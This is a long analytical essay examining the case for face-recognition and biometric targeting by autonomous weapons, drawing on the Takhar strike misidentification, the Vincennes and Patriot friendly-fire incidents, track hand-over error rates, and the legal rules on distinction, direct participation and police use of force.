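American officials agreed that Amanullah was the man they had aimed at. They said he was leading a double life and that his real name was Muhammad Amin. A team from ISAF and two Afghan ministries reviewed the strike within ten days. It concluded that the target had been in the car, but could not rule out civilian casualties.

The team's leader, Italian general Luigi Scollo, called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate" in ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010). In video from the aircraft, the team saw no campaign material on the outside of the car. Scollo asked why an election official or candidate had been travelling with a known terrorist.

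David Petraeus, the American general in command, was equally firm. When Grey asked why the military thought this was the right man, Petraeus replied that "we didn't think", "we knew", and cited days of continuous surveillance confirmed by other intelligence. A NATO spokesman told NPR (*Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?*, 2011) that the military had tracked the man for nearly six months. Another official said insurgents had talked afterwards about the target's death. The military said it had conclusive proof but could not publish it without exposing its methods.

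#### The Afghanistan Analysts Network's account

Kate Clark investigated the strike for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, and concluded that Amin and Amanullah were two different people. She interviewed survivors, police and Afghan officials. She also interviewed senior officers of the special forces unit responsible, who explained how they had chosen the target.

emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes her report on the steps. A detainee in American custody gave information that led the unit to one of his relatives, Muhammad Amin, as the shadow deputy governor. Analysts then monitored phones to map the people around Amin. One number he called was in Kabul. They came to believe that the SIM card for that number had passed to Amin, and that he had started using the phone and calling himself Zabet Amanullah. From then on, they followed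 the phone.

According to Clark, the phone had always belonged to the real Amanullah. He had fought the Soviet occupation in the 1980s and later served as a Taliban commander, but laid down his arms in 2001. He lived openly in Kabul and appeared in the local media during the campaign. The governor of Takhar told NPR that Amanullah had kept in contact with some Taliban fighters, which would explain why a Taliban commander had his number.

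The unit never looked into Amanullah's biography. When Clark pressed its officers about him, they said they had been "targeting the telephones", not tracking a name.

Muhammad Amin was alive, and Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist then at Harvard, interviewed him in Pakistan about six months after the strike. Amin carried identity papers in that name and said he had spoken to Amanullah by phone about two days before the attack. Foust (2011), in *Pretty Unreal*, quotes the network's reply to ISAF that Clark checked the special forces' information about Amin against his own account and two other independent sources.

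#### Which account is more likely

Clark's account is considerably stronger, because other people can check much of it. A living man matches the military's description of its target, while the evidence that the target is dead remains secret. That evidence could be better than it sounds, but the insurgents' talk after the strike is weak evidence of Amin's death, since ISAF had publicly announced it and they may have been repeating the news. Amin said he saw his own name in the media and did not discuss it with anyone.

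The phone call is also hard to reconcile with the American account. The unit was monitoring the phone that Amanullah carried. If Amin's recollection is right, that phone was used for a call with him two days before the unit killed Amanullah on the theory that he was Amin.

The six months of tracking prove less than the spokesman suggested. Good surveillance is evidence that the unit followed the same man from day to day, but it adds no support to the original inference that he was Muhammad Amin. Both accounts are consistent with the unit having followed the right phone to the right car, and Clark attributes the error to the step that linked a name to the phone. In *The Takhar Case*, Clark (2014) writes that the military had also assumed that everyone travelling with Amanullah was one of his fighters, and that it had never accepted that it made a mistake.

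No court has ruled on Amanullah's identity. His son-in-law Habib Rahman, who also lost two brothers and two uncles, brought a case in London over a British police agency's alleged role in compiling the target list. A judge dismissed it in November 2013 because there was too little evidence that the agency had been involved.

The Takhar strike is a single case, and counting such errors would require access to secret records. But the method was apparently common. In February 2014, the Afghanistan Analysts Network drew attention to a report that the NSA was relying mainly on electronic surveillance, rather than human informants, to locate targets for drone strikes.

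#### Whether biometrics would have helped

A defender of biometric weapons could reasonably cite Takhar in support of the proposal. With a reliable photograph of Muhammad Amin, a face comparison might have shown that Amanullah, the man in Kabul, was someone else. DNA might have shown this too, because the Americans were holding one of Amin's relatives. If the two were closely enough related, a sample from Amanullah could have shown that he was not from the same family.

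Both checks would have needed a reference that didn't depend on the analysts' mistake. Once the analysts had decided that Amanullah was Amin's alias, they could have filed a campaign photograph of Amanullah under Amin's name, and the camera would then have matched it to the man in the car. They could have discovered the mistake more simply, since Amanullah was living openly in the capital and, according to Clark, any local official in Takhar could have explained that he and Amin were different men.

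A transmitter in Amanullah's body would not have prevented the error, because the unit would still have followed him under the wrong name, only more reliably. It would have solved the problem of a phone changing hands, which the analysts believed had happened but Clark found had not.

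## Passing an identification between machines

The unit that killed Zabet Amanullah had tracked one phone for months but attributed it to the wrong man. A network of machines can make a similar mistake in seconds. The argument's fourth premise holds only if the machine that fires can find the right person from just a name, a number and a position. Sharing an identification can make it more reliable, but only if the shared data all refer to the same person and the machines do not all make the same mistake.

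### What a network adds

A drone above a street may capture little more than the top of a man's head, while a camera at a doorway captures his whole face. If the two share data, the drone can follow him after the camera matches his face. Machines that share a watchlist can also search for him in many places at once.

Nyagudi, writing as Musandu (2014), describes how one weapon might hand a target over to another. Each time a weapon senses a target, it creates a "codified key", a record that includes the target's name and number, a label such as hostile or neutral, the sensor readings and the time. Weapons exchange these keys so that one with more suitable equipment can take over. When several targets are moving, most hand-overs need an extra robot "to prevent target loss during a swap".

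The system would cancel an attack if a key triggered conflicting instructions or contained a detectable fault. This is a sensible precaution, but it could miss a well-formed key that gives a stranger's position under the wanted man's name. The paper reports no test of the scheme.

### How a name ends up on the wrong person

A *track* is a system's continuing record of one moving object or person, built from successive sensor readings. The system attaches a person's name to the track and may have matched their face only once, at the start. The numbers below are illustrative.

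Tracking software typically predicts where each person will be in the next frame and assigns each new sighting to the track whose prediction fits best. Suppose a wanted man and a stranger walk towards each other, and one briefly hides the other from the camera. If both turn back at that moment, the software may swap their tracks because it predicted that they would walk past each other. It would then label the stranger with the wanted man's name and high similarity score. If one crossing in 100 caused a swap, the chance of 20 crossings without a swap would be about 82%.

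Hand-over errors make even a very good match less reliable. In the earlier example of ten people in a house, a match was right 99% of the time. If the hand-over then kept the name with the right person 90% of the time, the second machine would aim at the wanted man about 89% of the time, though its operators might still see the original 99%.

Losing sight of someone is harder to recover from. If a man goes into a building, software that picks the closest match among the people coming out will choose someone even if he is still inside. A similarity threshold can reject poor candidates, but in the VReID-XFD competition, software matched people badly in steep overhead footage.

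The second machine could check the face again just before it fires. This would catch many swaps if the machine has a usable view and compares the face with the watchlist photograph. If it instead compares the face with a picture that the first machine took after the swap, it will confirm the stranger as the target.

A second check does not help when the watchlist itself is wrong. Suppose a clerk files a cousin's photograph under the wanted man's name. Every machine with that list will then search for the cousin. If each camera recognises the face on file 90% of the time, independently of the others, the cousin has a 99.9% chance of being matched at least once as he passes three of them. Better cameras would find him sooner. A network does make the error easier to correct, since one deletion can reach every machine still in contact.

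Messages also go out of date. A man walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, and on a crowded pavement several other people may by then be closer to the reported position than he is. A time-stamp lets the second machine reject an old message, but doesn't give the man's new position. Jamming can delay or block a message, and false data can put the wrong name or position into it. Musandu accepts that designers must expect tampering and deception to cause some unwanted attacks.

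### When two machines agree

Requiring two machines to agree before an attack can greatly reduce false matches if their errors are independent. Two such machines that each falsely match one person in 1,000 would both falsely match one person in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

The calculation fails if the errors have a common cause. An innocent man may look so much like the wanted man that any camera would confuse the two, or both machines may use the same mislabelled photograph. The second machine then repeats the first one's mistake almost every time, so the joint rate stays near one in 1,000. In general, the joint rate is the first machine's false match rate multiplied by the chance that the second machine repeats the error.

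The table applies this to the earlier crowd of 10,000 people with one wanted man among them. Each machine recognises him 90% of the time, so both recognise him 81% of the time if their misses are independent. The last column uses Bayes' rule, as before.

| Chance that the second machine repeats a false match | Rate at which both falsely match | Share of joint matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
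| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 89% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 14% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 7% |

Even a modest overlap in the two machines' errors removes most of the benefit of a second check. If the second machine repeats one in ten of the first machine's errors, more than half of the matches they agree on are wrong. An army would therefore have to measure how often its machines make the same mistake, because it cannot work this out from each machine's separate error rate.

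Two drones with the same software and the same watchlist photograph probably make many of the same errors, even if they view a person from different sides. The second view mainly helps with blur, shadow and awkward angles. A different kind of evidence, such as a DNA reading, helps more, unless the watchlist entry contains the wrong person's DNA as well as the wrong photograph.

Nyagudi's monograph rightly calls for several on-board modules "designed in different ways", so that a fault in one need not affect the others. But he also treats agreement between modules as if it were the probability that they are right. If the modules that compare a vehicle's readings agree "by 89.9%" that it is on the equator, he considers it overwhelmingly probable that the vehicle is in the right area. The modules could agree and still be wrong if they all rely on the same faulty satellite signal.

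### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missiles' impact.

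The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the F-14 label to a radio reply from another aircraft. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport, but the zone in which his equipment picked up replies did not follow the airliner and stayed near the runway for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft, probably parked there, answered with a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s, and the operator attributed the reply to the airliner.

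He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague gave the track that label on the ship's large display. The airliner had sent only a civilian code, and the ship's main computer never linked the military code to it. The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

The crew also told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, blames a reassigned track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while the frigate USS Sides tracked it as 4131. When the system matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, it kept 4131. It then gave 4474 to a distant American jet that was descending towards its carrier. According to Cox, when the captain asked what 4474 was doing, he was told it was descending at 450 knots,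 which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

The investigation's timeline supports part of this. About five minutes after take-off, an operator briefly selected 4474 and got data on an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although the ship's radar data showed the airliner at about 380.

But the investigators thought the false reports arose because stress had led an officer to fit what he saw to the attack he expected, or because he had confused range with altitude. They also ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft held the number 4131 at the same time. That does not exclude Cox's explanation, which concerns two aircraft that held 4474 one after the other. A bigger problem for Cox's explanation is that 4474 had apparently dropped out of the system before the last and most urgent reports of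 a descent. The renumbering may have helped to start the false belief, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, since they already assumed the unidentified aircraft was hostile. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

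The network had carried the F-14 label to the Sides, about 18 miles away. Cox writes that the ship's captain, David Carlson, saw a steady climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, and correctly took the aircraft for an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that it had better information.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one after a battery had too little contact with other units and the other after several units had agreed on the same mistake.

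On 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the radio query. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery had also not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

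The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that the Tornado was flying in a pair and that the other aircraft's transponder was working.

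US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list of causes is longer and more convincing, and includes the battery's isolation, its crew's training and the computer's very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

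Eleven days later, near Karbala in Iraq, the units were in contact with each other. A battery mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified the aircraft as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. According to the military's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two missiles fired, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

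The summary does not explain what fooled the operators. But both batteries used the same type of system to observe the same aircraft, so their errors were probably strongly correlated. The command centre formed a third opinion after hearing the first battery's.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the transponder system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. It also found that air defence systems lacked links and the ability to match one another's tracks, though people tended to assume they had both. Operators had learned to trust the software. The war involved about 41,000 coalition flights and nine attacking ballistic missiles, so even a very rare error was likely to affect some friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing that also blamed training.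 Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking everything else in the air had weakened.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a press report that a Kuwaiti fighter might have been responsible. Neither account establishes whether the error came from a sensor, a shared track or a pilot's judgement.

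### From aircraft to people

These cases all involved aircraft, and nobody was trying to identify an individual. The Vincennes's crew got the type of aircraft wrong, and the Patriot crews mistook aircraft for missiles. The error rates are therefore almost useless for estimating how often a network would confuse two people.

People are in some ways harder to follow than aircraft. They pass within a metre of each other, change direction without warning, disappear through doors and don't carry transponders that identify them. But a man on foot is usually a less urgent threat than a jet heading for a ship, so a machine may have time to look again. The second machine can also check his face, whereas the Vincennes's crew could not see the airliner.

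Similar errors could arise and spread in a drone network. Reusing track numbers could direct a weapon to the wrong man, just as a reused number may have misled the crew of the Vincennes. Two drones that make the same wrong face match could reassure their operators, as the two Patriot batteries did. A network designer can reduce the first risk by never reusing a number during an operation. The second is harder to remove, because the drones may share software, photographs and the intelligence behind the watchlist.

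### Isolated weapons that need to ask questions

Nyagudi's monograph sets out rules for isolating the weapons so that they are hard to hack. Data should flow only one way, from the weapon to the command centre. Nobody should be able to control or reset the weapon through mainstream networks, and it should depend as little as possible on communications that an enemy could degrade.

Later in the same monograph, weapons send "complex queries" to command centres and powerful computers when they cannot solve a problem on board. A weapon that can only transmit cannot receive the answers. Suppose a drone takes over a track and cannot confirm that it is following the man another drone identified. Under the one-way rule, it can report the uncertainty, but nobody can tell it to stop.

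If the rules are aimed at hackers on public networks, a private encrypted link could satisfy most of them, but the one-way rule makes no exception for private links. Nyagudi also suggests connecting a robot to a besieged building's security cameras and telephones, which is hard to reconcile with isolation. He acknowledges that isolation may conflict with more open designs, and that relying on outside computers makes a secure link harder to build.

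The designer still has to decide what the weapon does when no answer arrives. If it holds its fire, an enemy can protect a wanted man by jamming the link, and the weapon loses the ability to work without communications, which the Congressional Research Service described as an advantage. If it attacks, it relies on the last name and position it received, even though the track may since have moved to somebody else.

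## When an identified person may lawfully be attacked

The law of armed conflict permits attacks on people because they belong to an enemy force or because of what they are doing at the time. It contains no rule that an attacker may kill a person once the weapon has correctly matched him to its list, which is the argument's fifth premise. A correct match can help to justify an attack only if the attacker also has sound, current evidence of that membership or conduct.

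### Status, conduct and name

Lawyers call the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives the rule of *distinction*. In an attack by status, the target is a member of the enemy's armed forces. He may be cleaning a rifle, eating or asleep. The attacker needs to recognise the uniform and has no need of a name. (Medics and chaplains are exceptions.)

An attack by conduct targets a civilian who is taking part in the fighting. If a shopkeeper fires a mortar at passing troops, they may shoot back without knowing who he is. If he was acting on his own, they may no longer attack him when he is back behind his counter an hour later, though the police may arrest him. His face is the same both times, so recognizing it is not enough to establish whether he may be attacked.

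In an attack by name, the planners start with an individual. On 18 April 1943, American fighters shot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Americans had learned his route from decoded messages. They chose him because of who he was, but they could lawfully attack him because he was a serving officer in an enemy navy. If they had confused him with another Japanese admiral, they would still have killed a lawful target.

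A name on a weapon's target list represents somebody's judgement that the person belongs to an enemy force or is taking part in the fighting, and a face match cannot test whether that judgement is correct.

### Direct participation in hostilities

A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a *direct part in hostilities*. No treaty defines the phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its own interpretation in 2009, after several years of meetings with experts. It isn't binding, but lawyers on all sides refer to it.

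The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets three tests for whether an act counts as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a specific operation of which the act is an integral part. And the act must be designed to support one side in the war against another.

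Whether a civilian may lawfully be attacked depends on the details of what he is doing. According to the ICRC, loading bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's raid counts as direct participation in hostilities, even if nobody has chosen the target yet, but moving the same bombs from a factory to a storehouse for some future use does not. A driver who does not know that his lorry contains a bomb keeps his protection from attack. A camera might record much the same picture in all three cases. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a lawful target, even combined with his clothes, gestures and location.

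Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which includes travelling to an attack and returning from it. They regain it once they have, for example, hidden the weapon and gone on to do something else. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it, arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. So a man whom a drone filmed firing a rocket on Monday is, if he belongs to no armed group, a protected civilian again on Tuesday. Even if a weapon correctly recognised him on Tuesday from Monday's film, there would be no lawful ground for attacking him.

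### Members of armed groups

If members of organised armed groups regained civilian protection whenever they stopped fighting, they could live as "farmers by day and fighters by night", while the soldiers on the other side remained lawful targets at all times. The ICRC's solution is the concept of *continuous combat function*. Under this concept, a person whose lasting role in a group is to take a direct part in hostilities stops being a civilian, and the enemy may attack him at any time until he gives up the role.

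The category covers people who prepare, carry out or command attacks, and recruits whom the group has trained and equipped to fight but who have not yet done so. It excludes recruiters, financiers, propagandists, general trainers, and people who make or smuggle weapons without being involved in a specific operation. In the ICRC's view, these people remain civilians. Courts may convict them for what they do, but nobody may target them. An attack on nearby fighters may still lawfully kill them if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

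A uniform, a distinctive sign or certain weapons can be evidence of the role, as can repeated fighting in circumstances that point to a permanent role. The ICRC rules out family ties and abstract affiliation because they are too prone to error and abuse. A defensible watchlist would therefore need to record what each person does for the group, not just that they are a member, along with how the army knows this and how recently it checked.

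*The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Bosch, 2014) reviews criticism of the category from both directions. Kenneth Watkin, formerly the senior lawyer of the Canadian forces, objected in 2010 that the category treats the two sides unequally, since insurgents may attack an army's cook but the army may not attack theirs. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the guidance with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. The manual allows attacks on people who belong to a hostile group formally or functionally, which can include some who do support work.

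Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had the opposite worry in 2010, that a category letting states attack people between fights makes them more likely to kill someone who has already left the group. Face recognition increases that danger because it can find a man years after anyone last saw him fight.

The dispute over support staff matters for any weapon that carries a list of targets. Two allied armies with identical evidence about a man could disagree about whether he is a lawful target or a civilian. If they shared a watchlist without recording which definition each had used, one ally's weapon could correctly identify a man and kill him even though that ally's own lawyers would have classed him as a civilian.

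### People who are out of the fight

A fighter is *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight") if he is in the enemy's power, has clearly shown that he intends to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious, shipwrecked, wounded or sick. The enemy must not attack him unless he does something hostile or tries to escape. The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

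Fighters returning from an attack are still taking part in it, according to the ICRC, and their opponents may pursue and kill them. A weapon would therefore have to distinguish a retreating fighter from a surrendering one. Both may have dropped their rifles, and recognising their faces does not help to tell them apart.

### Where a face match helps

Some lawyers who favour face recognition in targeting accept most of these limits. They argue that identity is generally irrelevant in fighting between uniformed armies. Even a false match need not make an attack unlawful, because the person hit may be another enemy soldier. They also consider face recognition useless against civilians who take part in fighting sporadically, since only their conduct determines whether they may be attacked.

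On this view, identifying individuals becomes useful against members of armed groups who hide among civilians and depend on not being recognised. If an army already has good evidence of a fighter's role, it can use a camera to pick him out of a crowd without sending soldiers close enough to be shot, and an attack on him alone may kill fewer bystanders than a larger operation to find him. Consistent with this view, the ICRC's experts distinguished troops responding to an attack, who usually know only what the people in front of them are doing, from operations planned on solid intelligence about a person's role, which can strike him when he is not fighting.

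This is the best legal argument for the proposal, and it is reasonable. But its central example assumes that the target is lawful, that stopping him is urgent, that excessive harm to bystanders is unlikely and that nothing short of killing him would work, so identification is the only question left. The argument shows that face recognition could help carry out a lawful decision that somebody else has made, but it does not prove the fifth premise, which it assumes.

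A database could also hold the faces of people whom nobody should attack, such as local doctors and aid workers. That might prevent some mistakes, as long as being missing from the database never counted against anyone. Civilians do not have to register with an army to be protected from attack.

The same lawyers warn that an army that kills people to prevent future attacks can easily go from killing those who still pose a threat to killing those who no longer do. Attacking people who are no longer a threat punishes them for what they did, and the law of armed conflict gives no right to do that. The ICRC likewise describes loss of protection as a consequence of military necessity, not a sanction for crime.

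Biometric records make it easier to slip into targeting people for what they did in the past, because so many of the records concern the past. A fingerprint on part of a bomb from 2010 is good evidence that a man handled it in or before 2010. A prosecutor could still use that evidence, but a commander deciding whether to kill him today would need to know what he has been doing since.

### The Israeli judgment of 2006

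In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court considered what an army must know about a named target. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and another organisation had challenged the government's policy of killing individual Palestinian militants. According to the petitioners, these attacks had killed close to 300 members of armed groups and about 150 civilians nearby by the end of 2005. The court set conditions for judging each killing and declined to call such killings always lawful or always unlawful.

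The army must have thoroughly verified information about both the "identity and activity" of the person it means to attack. A good face match could supply much of the information about identity, but establishing activity requires other evidence, such as intercepted orders or reports from several informants. Someone who took part in hostilities once or occasionally and has since detached himself is protected, and the court ruled that the army may not attack him for what he did before.

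For a committed member, the court reached a result close to the ICRC's through different reasoning. It classed the militants as civilians throughout. But if a man had joined an armed organisation that had become his "home" and carried out a chain of attacks, the court treated the short rests between them as preparation for the next attack, so he had no protection during those rests.

The court also set conditions that identifying the target does not satisfy. The army must not kill a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means, such as arresting and trying him, without too great a risk to its soldiers. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After the attack, an independent investigation must examine, among other things, whether the army identified the target correctly.

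The condition about bystanders matters even when the identification is perfect, as an attack from before the judgment shows. In July 2002, an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City to kill Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing. The bomb killed him and more than a dozen other people, many of them children. An Israeli commission concluded in 2011 that the harm had been disproportionate and blamed faulty intelligence about who was in and around the building.

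The judgment binds only Israel, and the preference for arrest makes most sense where an army already controls the territory, as an occupier does. Article 36 notes that lawyers still disagree about whether an attacker may kill a fighter at any time. The requirement to know both a person's identity and their activity is harder to dispute, because identity alone doesn't establish whether the army may lawfully kill them.

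### The stricter rule for policing

Under human rights law, a police officer may shoot someone only with good reason to believe that this particular person is about to kill or seriously injure somebody, so police cannot attack people on the basis of status. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) draws this rule from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, several of them about shootings along the ceasefire line in Cyprus. In the Cyprus cases, a person did not become a lawful target merely by ignoring a warning, wearing an enemy uniform or appearing to carry a weapon.

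The usual reference on police use of force is a set of United Nations principles from 1990, which allow police to shoot with intent to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime gives the examples of a bomber about to detonate his bomb and a hostage-taker about to kill a hostage. The principles are not a treaty, but human rights bodies have widely used them to decide whether force was arbitrary, according to an ICRC factsheet.

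Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) divides the standard into three requirements. Force must be necessary, it must be proportionate to the threat, and lethal force must be a last resort. The group campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, and it doubts that any machine could meet these requirements. Its strongest argument is about last resort, because police are supposed to try persuasion, negotiation and less dangerous weapons first, and a machine built only to find and kill someone can't try any of them. Its predictions about what software will never understand are less convincing, because some threats, such as a man firing into a crowd, take little interpretation to recognize.

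Brehm raises the problem that police often shoot because their own lives are in danger, a reason that disappears when a machine takes the officer's place. A robot may therefore be allowed to kill in fewer situations than the officer was, and better software would not change that. It could still act to save somebody else.

A killing can be unlawful even when the people killed were correctly identified. In March 1988, soldiers from Britain's Special Air Service followed three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar and shot them dead. The British authorities knew who the three were, but wrongly believed that they had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. The three had no weapons or detonator on them, and there was no bomb in the car. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1995, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated their right to life. It accepted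 that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, but faulted the planning, including the decision not to stop the suspects at the border and the failure to allow for possible errors in the intelligence.

A watchlist with three perfect photographs would have made the soldiers more confident about who the three people were, which was the only thing the authorities had right. It would not have corrected any of the authorities' mistakes.

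### Which rules apply to a siege

The law of armed conflict arguably applied to the Westgate attack. The gunmen belonged to al-Shabaab, which Kenyan troops had been fighting in Somalia since October 2011, and the group presented the attack as retaliation. Soldiers also helped to fight the gunmen.

The case for the policing standard is that the gunmen were killing shoppers in a city that the Kenyan state controlled. The ICRC treats hostage-taking and the execution of captives as crimes outside the conduct of hostilities, to which the state responds with law enforcement, even during a war. The experts it consulted disagreed about hostage-taking. The ICRC seems to treat shooting at civilians who are not captives differently, because this can count as direct participation in hostilities if the attack is designed to support one side in the war. So a gunman who shot at fleeing shoppers and later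 held others captive might have come under different rules at different times.

No court has settled the question for Westgate. After al-Shabaab killed almost 150 people at Garissa University in Kenya in April 2015, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on Kenya to respect both bodies of law. An ICRC casebook uses that statement to ask students whether Kenya's response was law enforcement or armed conflict. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, which has no authority over Kenya, applied the right to life to the 2004 school siege in Beslan, Russia. It condemned Russian forces for using tank cannon and flamethrowers while hostages were still inside.

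The law of armed conflict and the policing standard would both normally allow security forces to kill a gunman while he is shooting people. They differ if he later falls asleep in a storeroom. As a member of an enemy armed group with a combat role, he would still be a lawful target under the law of armed conflict, but the policing standard would require officers to arrest him if they could do so safely. A weapon that fires on a match, regardless of what the person is doing, would at best comply with the law of armed conflict.

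### Five people

The table applies both sets of rules to five people, assuming that the weapon makes no mistake about who they are.

| Person | Law of armed conflict | Policing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Listed commander who is surrendering | No attack | No lethal force |
| Former fighter who has left the group | No attack | No lethal force unless he threatens a life |
| Unlisted gunman shooting hostages | Attack allowed if he is an enemy fighter or his conduct counts as direct participation | Lethal force allowed if nothing less will stop him |
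| Listed person held among the hostages | No attack on a civilian; unclear for an enemy fighter | No lethal force |
| Cook employed by an armed group | No attack, according to the ICRC; possibly allowed under the American approach | No lethal force unless he threatens a life |

The commander was a lawful target until he put up his hands. His face still matches, perhaps better than before if he is now standing still and looking at the drone. He can save himself only if a person or a machine recognises the gesture. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island waved white cloths at an American Pioneer drone, and the sailors watching its video understood. People can also get this wrong. In February 2007, an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them, according to military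 logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The advice was at best doubtful, since the law protects anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, so a weapon's designers could not simply copy existing practice.

Leaving an armed group produces less evidence than joining one. A former fighter may have appeared in a recruitment video and several intercepted calls, then moved to another town to repair motorcycles. Under the ICRC's guidance, a lasting physical separation from the group and a return to civilian life are enough to make him a civilian again, even if he never announces that he has left. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that he is a civilian. Zabet Amanullah, whom American forces killed in Takhar in 2010, had laid down his arms in 2001, according to Kate Clark's investigation. If she is right, even a list that gave his correct name and his Taliban past would not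 have made him a lawful target. An expiry date on each entry would help, because somebody would need recent evidence to put a man back on the list.

In the reverse case, the gunman is on no list, so a search returns nothing, and a weapon that may fire only at a match would not fire while he went on killing. In July 2016, after hours of failed negotiation, Dallas police used an explosive charge on a remote-controlled robot to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot dead five officers. They justified killing him by what he had done that night and was still threatening to do, and that justification would have been the same if they had never learned who he was.

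If the listed person is one of the hostages, a correct match directs the weapon at a victim. He may be on the list only because somebody wanted to question him, in which case he is a civilian like the others. He could also be an enemy fighter whom a rival group has captured. The law protects a fighter held by his enemy, but it isn't obvious how that applies when a third party holds him. The policing standard is easier to apply, because a man tied to a chair is not a threat to anyone. His captors could also put an unloaded rifle in his lap, and a weapon that checked for a listed face and a firearm would find both. The ICRC considers that civilians whom fighters physically force to act as shields keep their protection, and an attacker who aims at the gunmen must still count them among the civilians the attack may harm.

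The list may correctly describe the cook as working for the armed group. He lives in its camp, carries its phone and appears in its photographs, so he may well be easier to find than its commanders. In the ICRC's view he is a civilian, though his work puts him in danger. If he picks up a rifle to help hold off an army assault, the army may attack him until he stops. If he uses the rifle to stop soldiers from murdering prisoners, he is defending others against unlawful violence and keeps his protection from attack. An army that follows the American manual might regard him as a target even while he is cooking, depending on how closely his work resembles that of a soldier in a support unit.

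## How sure an attacker must be, and what a human check adds

The five cases above assume that the attacker knows everything relevant about each person. In practice attackers act on incomplete information, and the law requires them to improve it as far as they can. Matching a face or a DNA profile is not enough to meet that requirement, contrary to the argument's sixth premise, because a match covers only part of what the attacker must check. Having a person approve the match helps only if that person can catch errors the machine missed.

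### The duty of target verification

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or orders an attack to do "everything feasible" to check that the target is lawful. The duty is also part of customary law, so it binds countries that have not joined the treaty, such as the United States. American military lawyers have long been wary of the word "everything". Rosenzweig and Pacholska write in *The Use of Facial Recognition for Targeting under International Law* that the Defense Department's current manual uses the phrase "taking feasible precautions" instead.

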